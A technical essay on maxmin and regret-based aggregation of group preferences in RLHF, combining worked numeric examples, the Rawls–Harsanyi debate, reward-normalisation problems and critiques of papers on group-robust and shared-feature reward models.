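| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the majority (80%) | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Reward for the minority (20%) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average per person | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Worst-off group | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Four people in five prefer A to either alternative, so A wins a majority vote. A also has the highest average reward, but it gives the minority no reward. B is the best single response for the worst-off group. Moving from A to B lowers each majority member's reward by 0.3 and raises each minority member's by 0.5. Zhong and colleagues limit their analysis of group rewards to policies that always give the same response to the same prompt, and under that restriction maxmin selects B.

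The minority is still the worse-off group under B, but a language model can vary its answers and raise the minority's expected reward by sometimes giving C. If it gives B with probability $p$ and C the rest of the time, the majority's expected reward is $0.7p$ and the minority's is $0.5p+(1-p)=1-0.5p$. As $p$ rises, the majority gains and the minority loses, so the lower of the two rewards is highest where they are equal, at $p=5/6$, where both groups get 0.583.

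Bringing A back into the mixture would not help. Under the least favourable weights, 5/12 for the majority and 7/12 for the minority, A is worth 0.417, and B and C are each worth 0.583. No policy can therefore have a weighted sum above 0.583, and the worst-off group's reward can't exceed the weighted sum.

Because B and C tie, a developer who knew the weights and trained on the weighted reward without a KL penalty could end up with any mixture of the two, including C every time. A KL penalty makes the solution unique, but the solution then also depends on how strong the penalty is.

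| Policy | A | B | C | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote or highest average | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Maxmin, one fixed response | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Maxmin, $\beta=1$ | 29% | 35% | 36% | 0.535 | 0.535 | 0.535 |
| Maxmin, $\beta=0.1$ | 17% | 56% | 28% | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| Maxmin, $\beta$ close to 0 | 0% | 83% | 17% | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.583 |

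The penalty keeps A at about one answer in six when $\beta=0.1$, but by $\beta=0.01$ A has all but disappeared.

When $\beta$ is close to 0, the minority is a fifth of the population but gets 7/12 of the weight, so each minority member counts 5.6 times as much as a majority member. If the minority were only 2% of the population, the policy would be the same, and each minority member would count about 69 times as much as a majority member.

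### What a random answer means for one person

In the example, majority members get an answer worth 0.7 five times in six and an answer worth nothing the rest of the time, so nobody receives the average of 0.583 from any single answer. If the model always gave B, everyone would get at least 0.5. The maxmin objective averages over answers before it takes the minimum, so it compares people's prospects before the model answers. The mixture looks fairer by that standard, but B looks fairer if fairness is about what people end up with.

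Lotteries are usually defended on the grounds that some goods can't be divided. If there is one dose of a medicine and two patients need it equally, a coin toss at least gives each the same chance. Random answers are harder to defend this way, because the model has no information about who is asking. Out of 600 answers, 100 are C. On average, 80 of those go to majority members, who each lose 0.7 compared with B, and 20 go to minority members, who each gain 0.5. A model that could distinguish the groups would give A to the majority and C to the minority, and everyone would get 1.

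How much this matters depends on how people use the model. Someone who asks hundreds of similar questions will get close to the average, so the lottery does them little harm beyond some inconsistency. It matters more to someone who asks one important question, because they depend on a single draw.

Since the objective also averages over prompts, a developer could get the same group rewards without randomness by always answering B on five sixths of a set of similar prompts and C on the rest. But a group could then do badly on every medical question and make up for it on recipes, which would not help members who only ask about medicine. A KL penalty also rules out fixed answers, because for any $\beta$ above zero, the maxmin policy gives some probability to every response that the reference model could produce.

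### The case for putting the worst-off first

The best-known defence of maxmin (philosophers usually write "maximin") comes from the political philosopher John Rawls in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls denies that greater advantages for many can make up for sacrifices imposed on a few. His difference principle allows inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged members of society. He asks what rules people would agree on behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their own wealth, talents or interests. He argues that they would judge each possible society by its worst position, since any of them might end up there.

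Maxmin is very cautious, and Rawls accepts that it is an unusual way to make decisions. He thinks it is reasonable when people have no sound basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and risk intolerable outcomes if they choose differently. Language-model training usually fits these conditions poorly. A developer often has a rough idea of how large each group is, and users care whether an answer is better than the minimum. Few answers are intolerable, though one that leaves out a medical warning might come close.

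Rawls later wrote, in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), that maxmin as a criterion of fairness and maxmin as a rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and defended the criterion without relying on the rule. Developers need this kind of defence because they aren't choosing in ignorance of which group they will belong to. If they disregard the groups' sizes, the reason has to be that fairness requires it.

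One such reason is reciprocity. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement*, his last full defence of the difference principle, Rawls argued that better-off people who publicly endorse the principle show those with less that they accept fair terms between the two groups. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, replies that this argument depends on considering unequal divisions in a particular order, and that nothing justifies that order.

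Amartya Sen (1974) compares the utilitarian, maxmin and leximin rules for dividing a cake among people who each gain less from every extra slice. If everyone benefits from cake in the same way, all three rules recommend equal slices. They disagree when some people benefit more from a slice than others, which is much like the situation of people who prefer different answers from a language model.

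In *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*, Sen derives leximin from a set of axioms and relates the proof to work by the economist Peter Hammond and others. Hammond's central axiom covers choices that affect only two people. If the same person is worse off under both options, the option that person prefers is at least as good as the other. If we treat the two groups in the example as two people, the axiom supports B over A, because the minority is worse off under both and prefers B. It doesn't settle the choice between B and C, because the minority is worse off under B and the majority under C. The axiom doesn't depend on the size of the gains and losses, so people who think that size matters have good reason to reject it.

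Rawls's argument is also narrower than its use in language-model training suggests. He was concerned with the basic institutions of a society and with goods such as income and opportunity, not with how satisfied people are with particular services. However, comparing groups rather than individuals is closer to Rawls than it may seem. Shenoy and Martin restate leximin, the stricter version of the difference principle, in terms of a representative person from each position in society.

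### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s and drawn the opposite conclusion. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) imagines someone in New York with two job offers, a dull one in the city and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means catching a plane, which might crash. Under maxmin, this person would have to stay in New York however small the risk and however good the job, and by the same reasoning nobody should ever cross a street.

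Harsanyi proposes that people behind the veil should assume an equal chance of being anyone in society. If they maximise expected utility, they will choose whatever gives the highest average utility. In the running example, such a person has an 80% chance of belonging to the majority, and so would choose A. Rawls objects to using probabilities without evidence for them. Harsanyi replies that nobody can avoid using probabilities, because people who follow maxmin behave as if they were almost certain to end up in the worst position.

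His other objections concern fairness. In one example, two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer with the drug. Harsanyi says that the difference principle would give the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, although the drug would do the other patient far more good. He finds it more disturbing that the principle always puts the worst-off person's interests first, even when that person gains almost nothing and everyone else loses a great deal.

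The same thing can happen in language-model training. Suppose response X is worth 1 to the majority and 0.50 to the minority, while response Y is worth 0.52 to the majority and 0.51 to the minority. With $\beta$ close to 0, maxmin selects Y every time because all the weight is on the minority. The minority gains 0.01, the majority loses 0.48, and the average reward per person falls from 0.90 to 0.52.

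The KL penalty can reduce this effect. If $\beta=0.1$ and the reference model gives X and Y equally often, the maxmin policy gives Y only about 52% of the time, because a gain of 0.01 is small compared with $\beta$. But this protects the majority largely by accident, because the reference model might already favour Y.

### Replies to the objection

Rawls defended the priority of the worst-off by appealing to Kant's principle that people should never treat one another merely as means. On this view, passing over someone because others would benefit more uses that person for the others' benefit. Harsanyi answers that refusing someone a resource they had no prior claim to isn't using them. He adds that if it were, ignoring one patient's urgent need to meet another's trivial one would be worse.

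Rawls replied to the medical example that maxmin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for the institutions of a whole society and not for a doctor's choice between two patients. Harsanyi answered that his cases are easy to enlarge. For example, a health service must decide whether to favour the patients who would benefit most or the sickest ones, a decision that affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asked how many people a choice must affect before different moral principles apply.

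Harsanyi seems right that the number of people involved can't by itself determine whether maxmin applies. A better defence of Rawls is that people are born into a society, can't easily leave it, and depend on its institutions all their lives. Most people can switch to another chatbot. The analogy with a society would be stronger if every developer served the same minority badly, or if people needed one particular model to deal with their employer or government.

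The two rules might also rarely disagree. Arrow, an economist whom Harsanyi quotes, thought that maxmin and utilitarianism would have similar practical consequences, but that maxmin would be unacceptable if the consequences differed. Harsanyi thinks they sometimes do differ, but he still sees a use for maxmin as an approximation in problems such as setting income tax, because it needs less detailed comparisons of people's utilities than the average rule does. Developers can't assume that the rules will agree, because the reason to use maxmin is that groups prefer opposite answers.

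Harsanyi's objection also applies to leximin, which chooses Y over X for the same reason as maxmin. But leximin does take account of people above the minimum, whom maxmin ignores. Suppose two responses are each worth 0.5 to the minority, but one is worth 0.9 to the majority and the other 0.7. Leximin always chooses the response worth 0.9, which is better for the majority and no worse for the minority. Maxmin with a KL penalty puts all its weight on the minority, so it gives the two responses in the same proportions as the reference model does. If the reference model gives them equally often, so does the trained policy, whatever the value of $\beta$.

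The dispute may not have a technical solution. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about moral ideals rather than decision theory. In his account, Rawls's model expresses ideals of autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, Harsanyi's expresses an impersonal concern for total utility, and whether each uses probabilities follows from those ideals. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* calls the result a standoff. It finds the argument for maxmin unconvincing, but also treats the simple sum of utilities as only one of many things that morality might require people to maximise. Some of the alternatives give extra weight to worse-off groups without giving them absolute priority.

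## Putting the rewards of different groups on one scale

Maxmin compares one group's expected reward with another's, but annotators' choices determine a group's rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. Those constants shift the group's expected reward by their average over prompts, which can change the policy that maxmin selects.

### A constant that changes the policy

In the running example, the majority's rewards for responses A, B and C are 1, 0.7 and 0, and the minority's are 0, 0.5 and 1. With $\beta$ close to 0, the maxmin policy gives B five times in six and C once in six, and both groups get an average reward of 0.583.

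Adding 0.6 to all the minority's rewards makes them 0.6, 1.1 and 1.6. Members of the minority still choose C over B 62% of the time and C over A 73% of the time, so we couldn't tell the two sets of rewards apart with any amount of data. But the minority now looks better off than before, and the maxmin policy becomes A half the time and B half the time. Both groups get 0.85 on the new numbers, but on the original numbers the minority gets 0.25, less than half of what it got before the change. If we subtract 0.6 instead, the policy gives B a third of the time and C two thirds, so on the original numbers the minority gets 0.83 and the majority 0.23.

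In a neural network, such a constant depends on accidents such as the starting weights and the details of training. Reward models that start from the same weights may end up with similar zero points, but the loss doesn't keep them similar.

The algorithm of Chakraborty and colleagues is vulnerable to this problem. In each round, it estimates every group's expected reward under the current policy, then trains on the reward model of the group with the lowest estimate. Their main text doesn't describe putting the rewards on a common scale before comparing them. Wang and colleagues include such a step before they combine the groups' rewards.

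### Consistent choices look like strong preferences

The size of the rewards is a separate problem. Suppose group $k$ has true utilities $U_k$, and its annotators choose $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(s_k\,[U_k(x,y_1)-U_k(x,y_2)]\big)$$

where $s_k$ measures how closely their choices follow their utilities. The fitted reward is then $s_kU_k$ plus a constant. The choices reveal only the product, so large fitted rewards could mean that the group cares a great deal, or just that its annotators are careful. Disagreement inside a group also shrinks its fitted rewards, just as it does in pooled data.

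Suppose the minority in the example has the same utilities as before but chooses three times as consistently ($s_k$ is 3 instead of 1). Its members now pick B over A 82% of the time instead of 62%, and their fitted rewards are 0, 1.5 and 3. The maxmin policy gives A 44% of the time and B 56%, so the minority's expected utility is 0.28, which is lower than before because its annotators chose more consistently.

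The direction of this effect depends on which response is given a reward of 0. Here it is the minority's least favourite response, so multiplying by 3 makes the group look better off. If it were the minority's favourite response instead, the group's rewards would be −3, −1.5 and 0, and the same consistency would make the group look worse off.

### Ways to set a common scale

One remedy is to measure each group's gain over the reference model by subtracting the average reward that the group gets from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which removes any constant added to the group's reward. It also guarantees that no group falls below its starting point, because the developer could always keep the reference model, which gives every group a gain of 0 and has no KL penalty. However, this treats all groups as equally well off at the start. If the reference model already suits the majority better, the minority's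 initial disadvantage is not counted.

Another option is to rescale each group's rewards so that its worst response is worth 0 and its best is worth 1. This removes both the constant and the multiplier, but it assumes that every group has the same amount at stake, so a group that barely cares which answer it gets counts as much as one that cares a lot. The result can also depend on a response that the policy never gives. If the example included a response D, worth 0 to the majority and −1 to the minority, the minority's rescaled rewards for A, B and C would be 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the maxmin policy would change to 9% A and 91% B. A language model can produce an enormous number of responses, so in practice the endpoints would depend on which ones the developer sampled.

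Rewards can also be rescaled either separately for each prompt or jointly across all prompts. Rescaling separately gives a question about fonts as much weight as one about medicine. Rescaling jointly can preserve a difference in weight between them, but the endpoints of the scale then depend partly on the arbitrary constants for individual prompts.

Developers can also compare win rates, meaning how often each group would prefer the policy's response to one from a fixed baseline:

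$$w_k(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\sigma\big(r_k(x,y)-r_k(x,y')\big)\big]$$

Comparing groups by their win rates against a baseline cancels the constant in each group's reward, and annotators can judge the two responses without a reward model. But a win rate is a poor measure of how much better a response is, and more consistent annotators have win rates farther from 50%. A group that the baseline already serves well will also have a low win rate, and maxmin would then favour that group. Chakraborty and colleagues train on rewards but evaluate their policies by win rate against the model they started from, so the group that is worst off by one measure may not be worst off by the other.

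The table shows the minority's expected utility under each method, measured on the original scale, with $\beta$ close to 0 and the reference model as the baseline. The method in the last row uses regret, the difference between the best that a group could get and what it gets.

| What the developer compares | Original rewards | Minority's rewards plus 0.6 | Minority's rewards tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
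| Raw rewards | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Gain over the reference model | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Rewards rescaled from 0 to 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Win rate against the reference model | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.77 |

All the remedies deal with the added constant. Which remedy handles the tripled rewards correctly depends on why they tripled. Rescaling is correct if the minority's annotators are only more careful, because the policy then shouldn't change, but it discards real information if the minority cares three times as much. The annotators' choices are identical in both cases, so the developer has to make an assumption. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) explicitly assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone's choices follow their utilities equally closely, which amounts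 to using the same value of $s$ for everyone.

### Minimising the largest regret

Regret is an older idea from decision theory. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) gives the usual definition for a system that must decide on behalf of a user without knowing the user's utility function. For each utility function that the user might have, the regret of a decision is the utility of the best decision minus the utility of this one. The system picks the decision whose largest possible regret is smallest. With several groups in place of several possible utility functions, the rule becomes

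$$\min_{\pi}\max_k R_k(\pi),\qquad R_k(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}u_k(\pi')-u_k(\pi)$$

Adding a constant to group $k$'s rewards raises both terms of $R_k$ equally, so the constant cancels. Multiplying the rewards by 3 triples the regret. In the example, the policy then gives B 45% of the time and C 55%, which leaves the minority with 0.77 and the majority with 0.32. Under raw rewards, the same change in the minority's choices made the minority worse off. Regret therefore fixes the zero point but not the scale, and it gives annotators a reason to exaggerate.

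Minimising the largest regret also differs from maxmin when rewards are perfectly comparable. In the earlier case, response X is worth 1 to the majority and 0.50 to the minority, and response Y is worth 0.52 and 0.51. Maxmin gives Y every time. Minimising the largest regret gives X about 98% of the time, because the majority loses 0.48 under Y while the minority loses only 0.01 under X. This answers much of Harsanyi's complaint about large sacrifices for tiny gains. But a group that no policy can serve well has little regret, so the rule gives it little weight, however badly off it is. Someone who agrees with Rawls's reasons for helping the worst-off would find that hard to accept.

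*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) studies how to learn one person's preferences through well-chosen questions. Its simulations on random data compared choosing questions to maximize worst-case utility with choosing them to minimize worst-case regret. Each method did better on the measure it optimized, and minimizing regret took more computation.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, apply regret to language models. They begin by sorting annotators into $K$ types from their choices alone and training a separate policy $\pi_k$ for each type with DPO. An annotator can belong partly to several types, with weights $\gamma_{i,k}$ that add up to 1 for each annotator $i$. To combine the policies into one, they solve

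$$\min_{\pi}\max_k\Big\{\big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[r_k]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k]\big]^{+}+\beta D_{\text{KL}}[\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}]\Big\}$$

The benchmark is $\pi_k$, which maximises reward minus the KL penalty, so another policy could give the group a higher reward. The regret would then be negative, and the plus sign in the formula sets it to zero. No reward model is needed, because the DPO reward $\beta\log(\pi_k/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ differs from $r_k$ only by a constant for each prompt, which cancels.

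Solving this problem directly would mean generating new text throughout training and keeping all $K$ policies in memory, so Chidambaram and colleagues propose a cheaper approximation:

1. Start from the reference model, with an equal weight $w_k$ for every type.
2. Weight annotator $i$'s choices by $\sum_k w_k\gamma_{i,k}$ and run DPO on a few batches of the data.
3. Estimate each type's regret under the new policy.
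4. Set the weights in proportion to $e^{\eta R_k}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and repeat from step 2.

The approximation has two weaknesses. Step 2 pools everyone's choices again with different weights, so it averages choice probabilities rather than rewards. Step 4, as printed, uses only the latest regrets. The usual multiplicative-weights method would multiply each old weight by $e^{\eta R_k}$, so a type whose regret stays higher than the others' would gain more and more influence. Under the printed rule, the weights become equal again as soon as the regrets are equal, even if unequal weights were needed to equalize the regrets.

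Chidambaram and colleagues prove guarantees for the aggregation step only when the final policy is an affine combination of the $\pi_k$, a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1. Their main theoretical result is about finding the types. If rewards are linear and each person makes a single choice between two responses, no amount of data reveals the mix of preferences in the population. One choice per person among three responses is enough, and they report that three-way choices also worked better in experiments. But three-way choices reveal only the product $s_kU_k$, so they don't separate strong feelings from consistent choices.

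### Why a high training loss is not a low reward

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid comparing rewards by comparing training losses. Their method, group-robust preference optimisation, minimises the largest DPO loss of any group:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_k\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_k)$$

where $\mathcal{D}_k$ contains group $k$'s choices. The loss depends only on reward differences, so constants don't affect it. All groups start with the same loss too. When the policy equals the reference model, it predicts every choice at 50:50, and the loss is $\ln 2=0.693$.

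The trouble is that groups have different lowest possible losses. If $p_k$ is a group's choice probability for a pair of responses and $p_\pi$ is the probability that the policy implies, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_k)=\mathbb{E}\big[H(p_k)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_k\|p_\pi)\big]$$

The first term is the entropy of the group's choices, which measures how unpredictable they are, and no policy can reduce it. Only the second term measures how badly the policy fits the group.

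Suppose one group picks A over B 95% of the time and another picks A 60% of the time. Their lowest possible losses are 0.199 and 0.673. Minimizing the higher of the two losses produces a policy that implies a 60% preference for A, which gives the first group a loss of 0.531. The second group still has the higher loss, so it gets all the weight, although the policy already fits it perfectly. Both groups prefer A and would get a higher expected reward if the policy gave A more often. A developer could subtract each group's lowest possible loss before comparing them, but estimating those minimums would probably require training a separate model for each group.

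This example assumes one policy that doesn't know who is asking. Ramesh and colleagues add the group's label to the prompt, so their model can give different groups different answers. With enough capacity and data, it could fit both groups in the example exactly, and the group weights would make no difference. In practice, the groups share the network's parameters, and a noisy group can still draw training effort away from groups that would benefit more. Ramesh and colleagues want to give extra weight to groups that are hard to learn, but a group can also have a high loss because its choices are unpredictable.

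They also derive the worst-loss objective from a maxmin objective over rewards, but the derivation relies on the policy being given the group label. Such a policy can act optimally for each group separately, so raising one group's reward doesn't lower the others'. A shared policy has to trade the groups' rewards off against each other, and the derivation doesn't show that the two objectives are equivalent in that case.

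### Is the worst-off group the one with the highest entropy?

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, claim that a developer can identify the worst-off group without comparing reward levels. Let $\nu_k$ be the policy that group $k$ would choose for itself, and $Z_k(x)$ the constant that makes that policy's probabilities sum to 1.

Lemma 4.1 states that the group with the lowest expected reward under the maxmin policy is the one whose own best policy, $\nu_k$, has the highest entropy averaged over prompts, meaning that it spreads its answers most widely.

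The running example shows that this can't be true in general. At $\beta=1$, the entropy of $\nu_k$ is 1.026 for the majority and 1.020 for the minority. If we subtract 2 from all the minority's rewards, even its favourite response is worth −1, less than the majority's least favourite, so the minority is worse off under every policy. But subtracting a constant doesn't change $\nu_k$, so the entropies stay the same, and according to the lemma the majority is still worst off.

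Rearranging the closed form of $\nu_k$, with $r_k$ as the reward, shows where the proof fails. For any policy $\pi$, and averaging over prompts,

$$-\frac{u_k(\pi)}{\beta}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[-\log\nu_k(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]-\log Z_k(x)$$

The worst-off group has the largest value of this expression. The term with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for every group, so Mukherjee and colleagues can ignore it. They also drop $\log Z_k(x)$, although it differs between groups and contains the arbitrary constant. They treat the remaining term as the entropy of $\nu_k$, but it is a cross-entropy because it averages over the shared policy's responses rather than those of $\nu_k$.

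A developer could repair the first mistake by shifting each group's rewards until $\log Z_k(x)=0$, which already holds for DPO rewards, but the lemma would still fail. In one counterexample, the reference model gives two responses equally often, and three groups' own best policies give the first response 90%, 10% and 50% of the time. The maxmin policy splits its answers evenly, as the indifferent third group would choose. At $\beta=1$ that group gets a reward of 0 and the other two get −0.51, so the group with the highest entropy is the best off.

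The group with the lowest reward has the highest entropy if $\log Z_k$ is the same for all groups, the reference model gives every response the same probability, and each group gets its own best policy. But maxmin has to compare groups under one shared policy, so this result doesn't apply.

The mistake affects one of the paper's main theoretical results, a bound on how much data is enough to find a nearly optimal maxmin policy. The part of the bound that covers identifying the worst-off group depends on the smallest difference in entropy between that group and any other. Without the lemma, this difference has no general connection to which group is worst off. The training algorithm compares estimated rewards, so the experiments don't rely on the lemma.

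Maxmin aggregation relies on the groups' rewards being comparable, and the main text describes no normalisation of the learned rewards. The model partly links the groups by treating each group's reward as a weighted average of the same few traits. But the choices can still leave each trait's zero point undetermined, so groups with different weights would have different constants added to their rewards.

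In the film-review experiment, the simulated groups started with comparable scores. The majority's score was a normalised measure of brevity, and the minority's was 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. Mukherjee and colleagues then turned these scores into training data by always marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as the winner. A response won whether it was ahead by 0.01 or 0.5, so the labels preserved neither the zero nor the scale of the original scores.

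## Learning what each group prefers

Maxmin needs a reward function for each group, so the developer has to know which annotators belong together. Sometimes the annotators' country or profession determines the groups in advance, and the developer can fit an ordinary reward model to each group's choices. Otherwise the developer has to infer the groups from the annotators' choices. Chakraborty and colleagues do this with a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method for fitting a model when some information is missing, in this case each annotator's group.

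### Sorting annotators by their choices

The developer decides on the number of groups, $K$, and starts with $K$ reward models. The algorithm then alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each annotator $h$ to the reward model that makes their recorded choices $\mathcal{D}_h$ most probable:

$$k(h)=\arg\max_k\prod_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}_h}\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_w)-r_k(x,y_l)\big)$$

2. Refit each reward model to the choices of the annotators now assigned to it, using the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

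Suppose an annotator has made three choices. The first reward model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the second gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. The products are 0.34 and 0.14, so the annotator joins the first group, although the second model gives the third choice a higher probability.

Step 1 uses only differences in reward, so the groups' rewards don't have to be on a common scale. If the refitting works, neither step can make the recorded choices less probable, and the grouping eventually stops changing. The grouping may still be poor, because it depends on the starting models. If those were identical, for example, they would all fit each annotator equally well.

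Chakraborty and colleagues tested the algorithm on users simulated by GPT-4. In each of three datasets, 60 training users were split equally between two groups with different tastes, and the researchers set $K=2$. After the fourth round, the algorithm had assigned all 60 users to the correct group.

This was an easy case, with exactly two kinds of user and nobody in between. With real annotators, the developer wouldn't know how many groups to look for. Fit to the training data can't determine the number, because adding a reward model never makes the recorded choices less probable. The developer would have to compare different values of $K$ on choices held out from training. The two groups were also the same size, whereas the usual reason for using maxmin is that one group is much smaller.

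The test also didn't show how well the algorithm works when each person makes only a few choices. Suppose two groups disagree about every pair of responses, and each member follows the group's preference 90% of the time. Even if the developer already knows both groups' preferences, sorting annotators by a single choice puts 10% of them in the wrong group. With three choices each, about 3% are misplaced, and with five, fewer than 1%. If members follow their group's preference only 60% of the time, 32% are misplaced with five choices and 15% with 25. Reducing the error to 2% takes about 100 choices per person, counting only pairs on which the groups disagree.

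With few choices per person, the algorithm can also find groups that don't exist. Suppose everyone has the same preferences and picks the longer of two responses half the time. If each person chooses once, the algorithm can put everyone who picked the longer response in one group and everyone else in another. It would then learn opposite reward functions for the two groups, and maxmin would compromise between them even though they differ only by chance. The false difference shrinks as each person makes more choices. With three choices each, the groups would pick the longer response 75% and 25% of the time, and with 25 choices each, 58% and 42%.

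Standard EM, which Chidambaram and colleagues use, better accounts for uncertainty by giving each annotator a probability of belonging to each group. But even this can't recover the groups if each annotator makes only one choice between two responses.

### Why small groups are learned badly

A small group is a problem even when the developer knows exactly who belongs to it. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features of the prompt and response, with weights $\theta_k$ for group $k$. Mukherjee and colleagues quote a bound on the error in the estimated weights $\hat\theta_k$ from earlier work by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao. Apart from constants and a small correction, it is

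$$\|\hat\theta_k-\theta_k\|_{\Sigma_k}\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{N_k}}$$

Here $N_k$ is the number of choices that group $k$ made, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. The constant $\gamma$ is small when rewards can be large, because nearly unanimous choices give little information about the exact size of a reward gap.

The error bound for a group shrinks with the square root of the number of choices it supplies, so halving the bound takes four times as much data. If a minority supplies 1% of the choices and the majority 99%, the minority's bound is about ten times as large as the majority's. Collecting more data in the same proportions reduces both bounds but leaves their ratio unchanged.

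The subscript $\Sigma_k$ means the formula measures error only along features that differed between the answers the group compared. If the minority's annotators never compared an answer that had a medical warning with one that didn't, the bound does not limit the error in the estimate of how much they value warnings.

Errors in measuring a small group's preferences do little damage in pooled training, which gives the group little weight. They matter more under maxmin, which can give the same group most of the weight. In the running example with three responses, the minority gets 7/12 of the weight however small it is, so the policy depends most on the reward function that the developer knows least about. In their own film-review experiments with maxmin, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the two groups fared about equally well only once the minority supplied about 20% of the data.

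### A feature layer for all groups

Their remedy, SharedRep-RLHF, is to let groups learn from each other's data. People who disagree about length may still agree that an answer should be correct, so the majority's choices can help the developer learn what a correct answer looks like. The reward model has a layer of $q$ features that all groups share, and each group has its own weights on them:

$$r_k(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{q}w_{k,j}\,f_j(x,y)$$

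Each group's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. In the film-review experiment, for example, one feature might measure brevity and another positive sentiment. The majority would then put all of its weight on brevity, and the minority most of its weight on sentiment. The developer fits the features to everyone's choices and each group's weights to that group's choices, assuming the developer knows which group each person belongs to.

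Mukherjee and colleagues compared this method with training a separate reward model for each group, and applied maxmin training after both. They used film reviews from the IMDb dataset and school maths problems from GSM8K. For GSM8K, correctness made up 20% of each group's score. The other 80% was brevity for the majority and Socratic style (reasoning through guiding questions) for the minority. The table shows the minority's mean score under each method. The figure in brackets is how often the minority scored the policy's response above that of a maxmin policy trained on the true scores.

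| Minority's share of the data | IMDb, separate models | IMDb, shared features | GSM8K, separate models | GSM8K, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 (21%) | 0.687 (25%) | 0.239 (20%) | 0.310 (30%) |
| 5% | 0.628 (25%) | 0.690 (26%) | 0.137 (5%) | 0.288 (25%) |
| 10% | 0.647 (28%) | 0.706 (32%) | 0.194 (11%) | 0.293 (29%) |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 (31%) | 0.277 (25%) |
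| 20% | 0.673 (24%) | 0.725 (31%) | 0.296 (32%) | 0.270 (23%) |
| Policy trained on true scores | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

On IMDb, shared features did better than separate models at every percentage of the data tested. With 1% of the data, shared features gave the minority a higher score than separate models did with 20%, but they closed less than half of the gap to the policy trained on the true scores.

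The maths results are mixed. Shared features did much better with up to 10% of the data, but separate models did better at 15% and 20%, on both mean score and win rate. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the higher mean score in only three of the five settings, yet they write that it "again dominates" on win rate. More data also didn't reliably raise the minority's scores. With separate models, the minority did worse with 5% of the data than with 1%, and with shared features it did worst with 20%. The reported margins of error are at most 0.004, far smaller than these differences, so they probably don't reflect how much results vary between training runs. The table covers only the minority, so it doesn't show whether the majority did worse.

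The theory behind the method is weaker than the IMDb results. Mukherjee and colleagues claim that, with shared features, every group's error shrinks with the square root of the whole dataset's size, $N$, rather than of $N_k$. This can't hold in general, because a group's weights affect only its own choices. A group that made no choices could have any weights, yet the bound on its error would still be small for a large dataset. The proof mistakenly applies one group's error to every group's comparisons.

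The experiments also had two groups and at least two shared features (2 for the IMDb reviews and 16 for maths). One feature could be the majority's reward function and another the minority's, so sharing features doesn't restrict what the model can learn. Both methods would produce the same two reward functions if the rewards were linear and training reached the lowest possible loss. The gains on IMDb therefore probably come from how the networks train. Training usually stops before the lowest loss, and by then the majority's data have shaped the features that the minority's weights use.

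### When sharing should help

Zhong and colleagues analyse the same idea more carefully for any number of groups, which they call parties. They too assume linear rewards built from $q$ shared features, where $q$ is much smaller than $d$, and they fit the features and all the groups' weights together. If each of $K$ groups makes $n$ choices, the error for every group is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(q^2+\frac{d\,q^2\log d}{K}+\log\frac{K}{\delta}\right)}$$

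The first term accounts for learning a group's own weights, and data from other groups cannot reduce it. The second accounts for learning the shared features and is divided among the groups. The third makes the bound hold for all groups at once.

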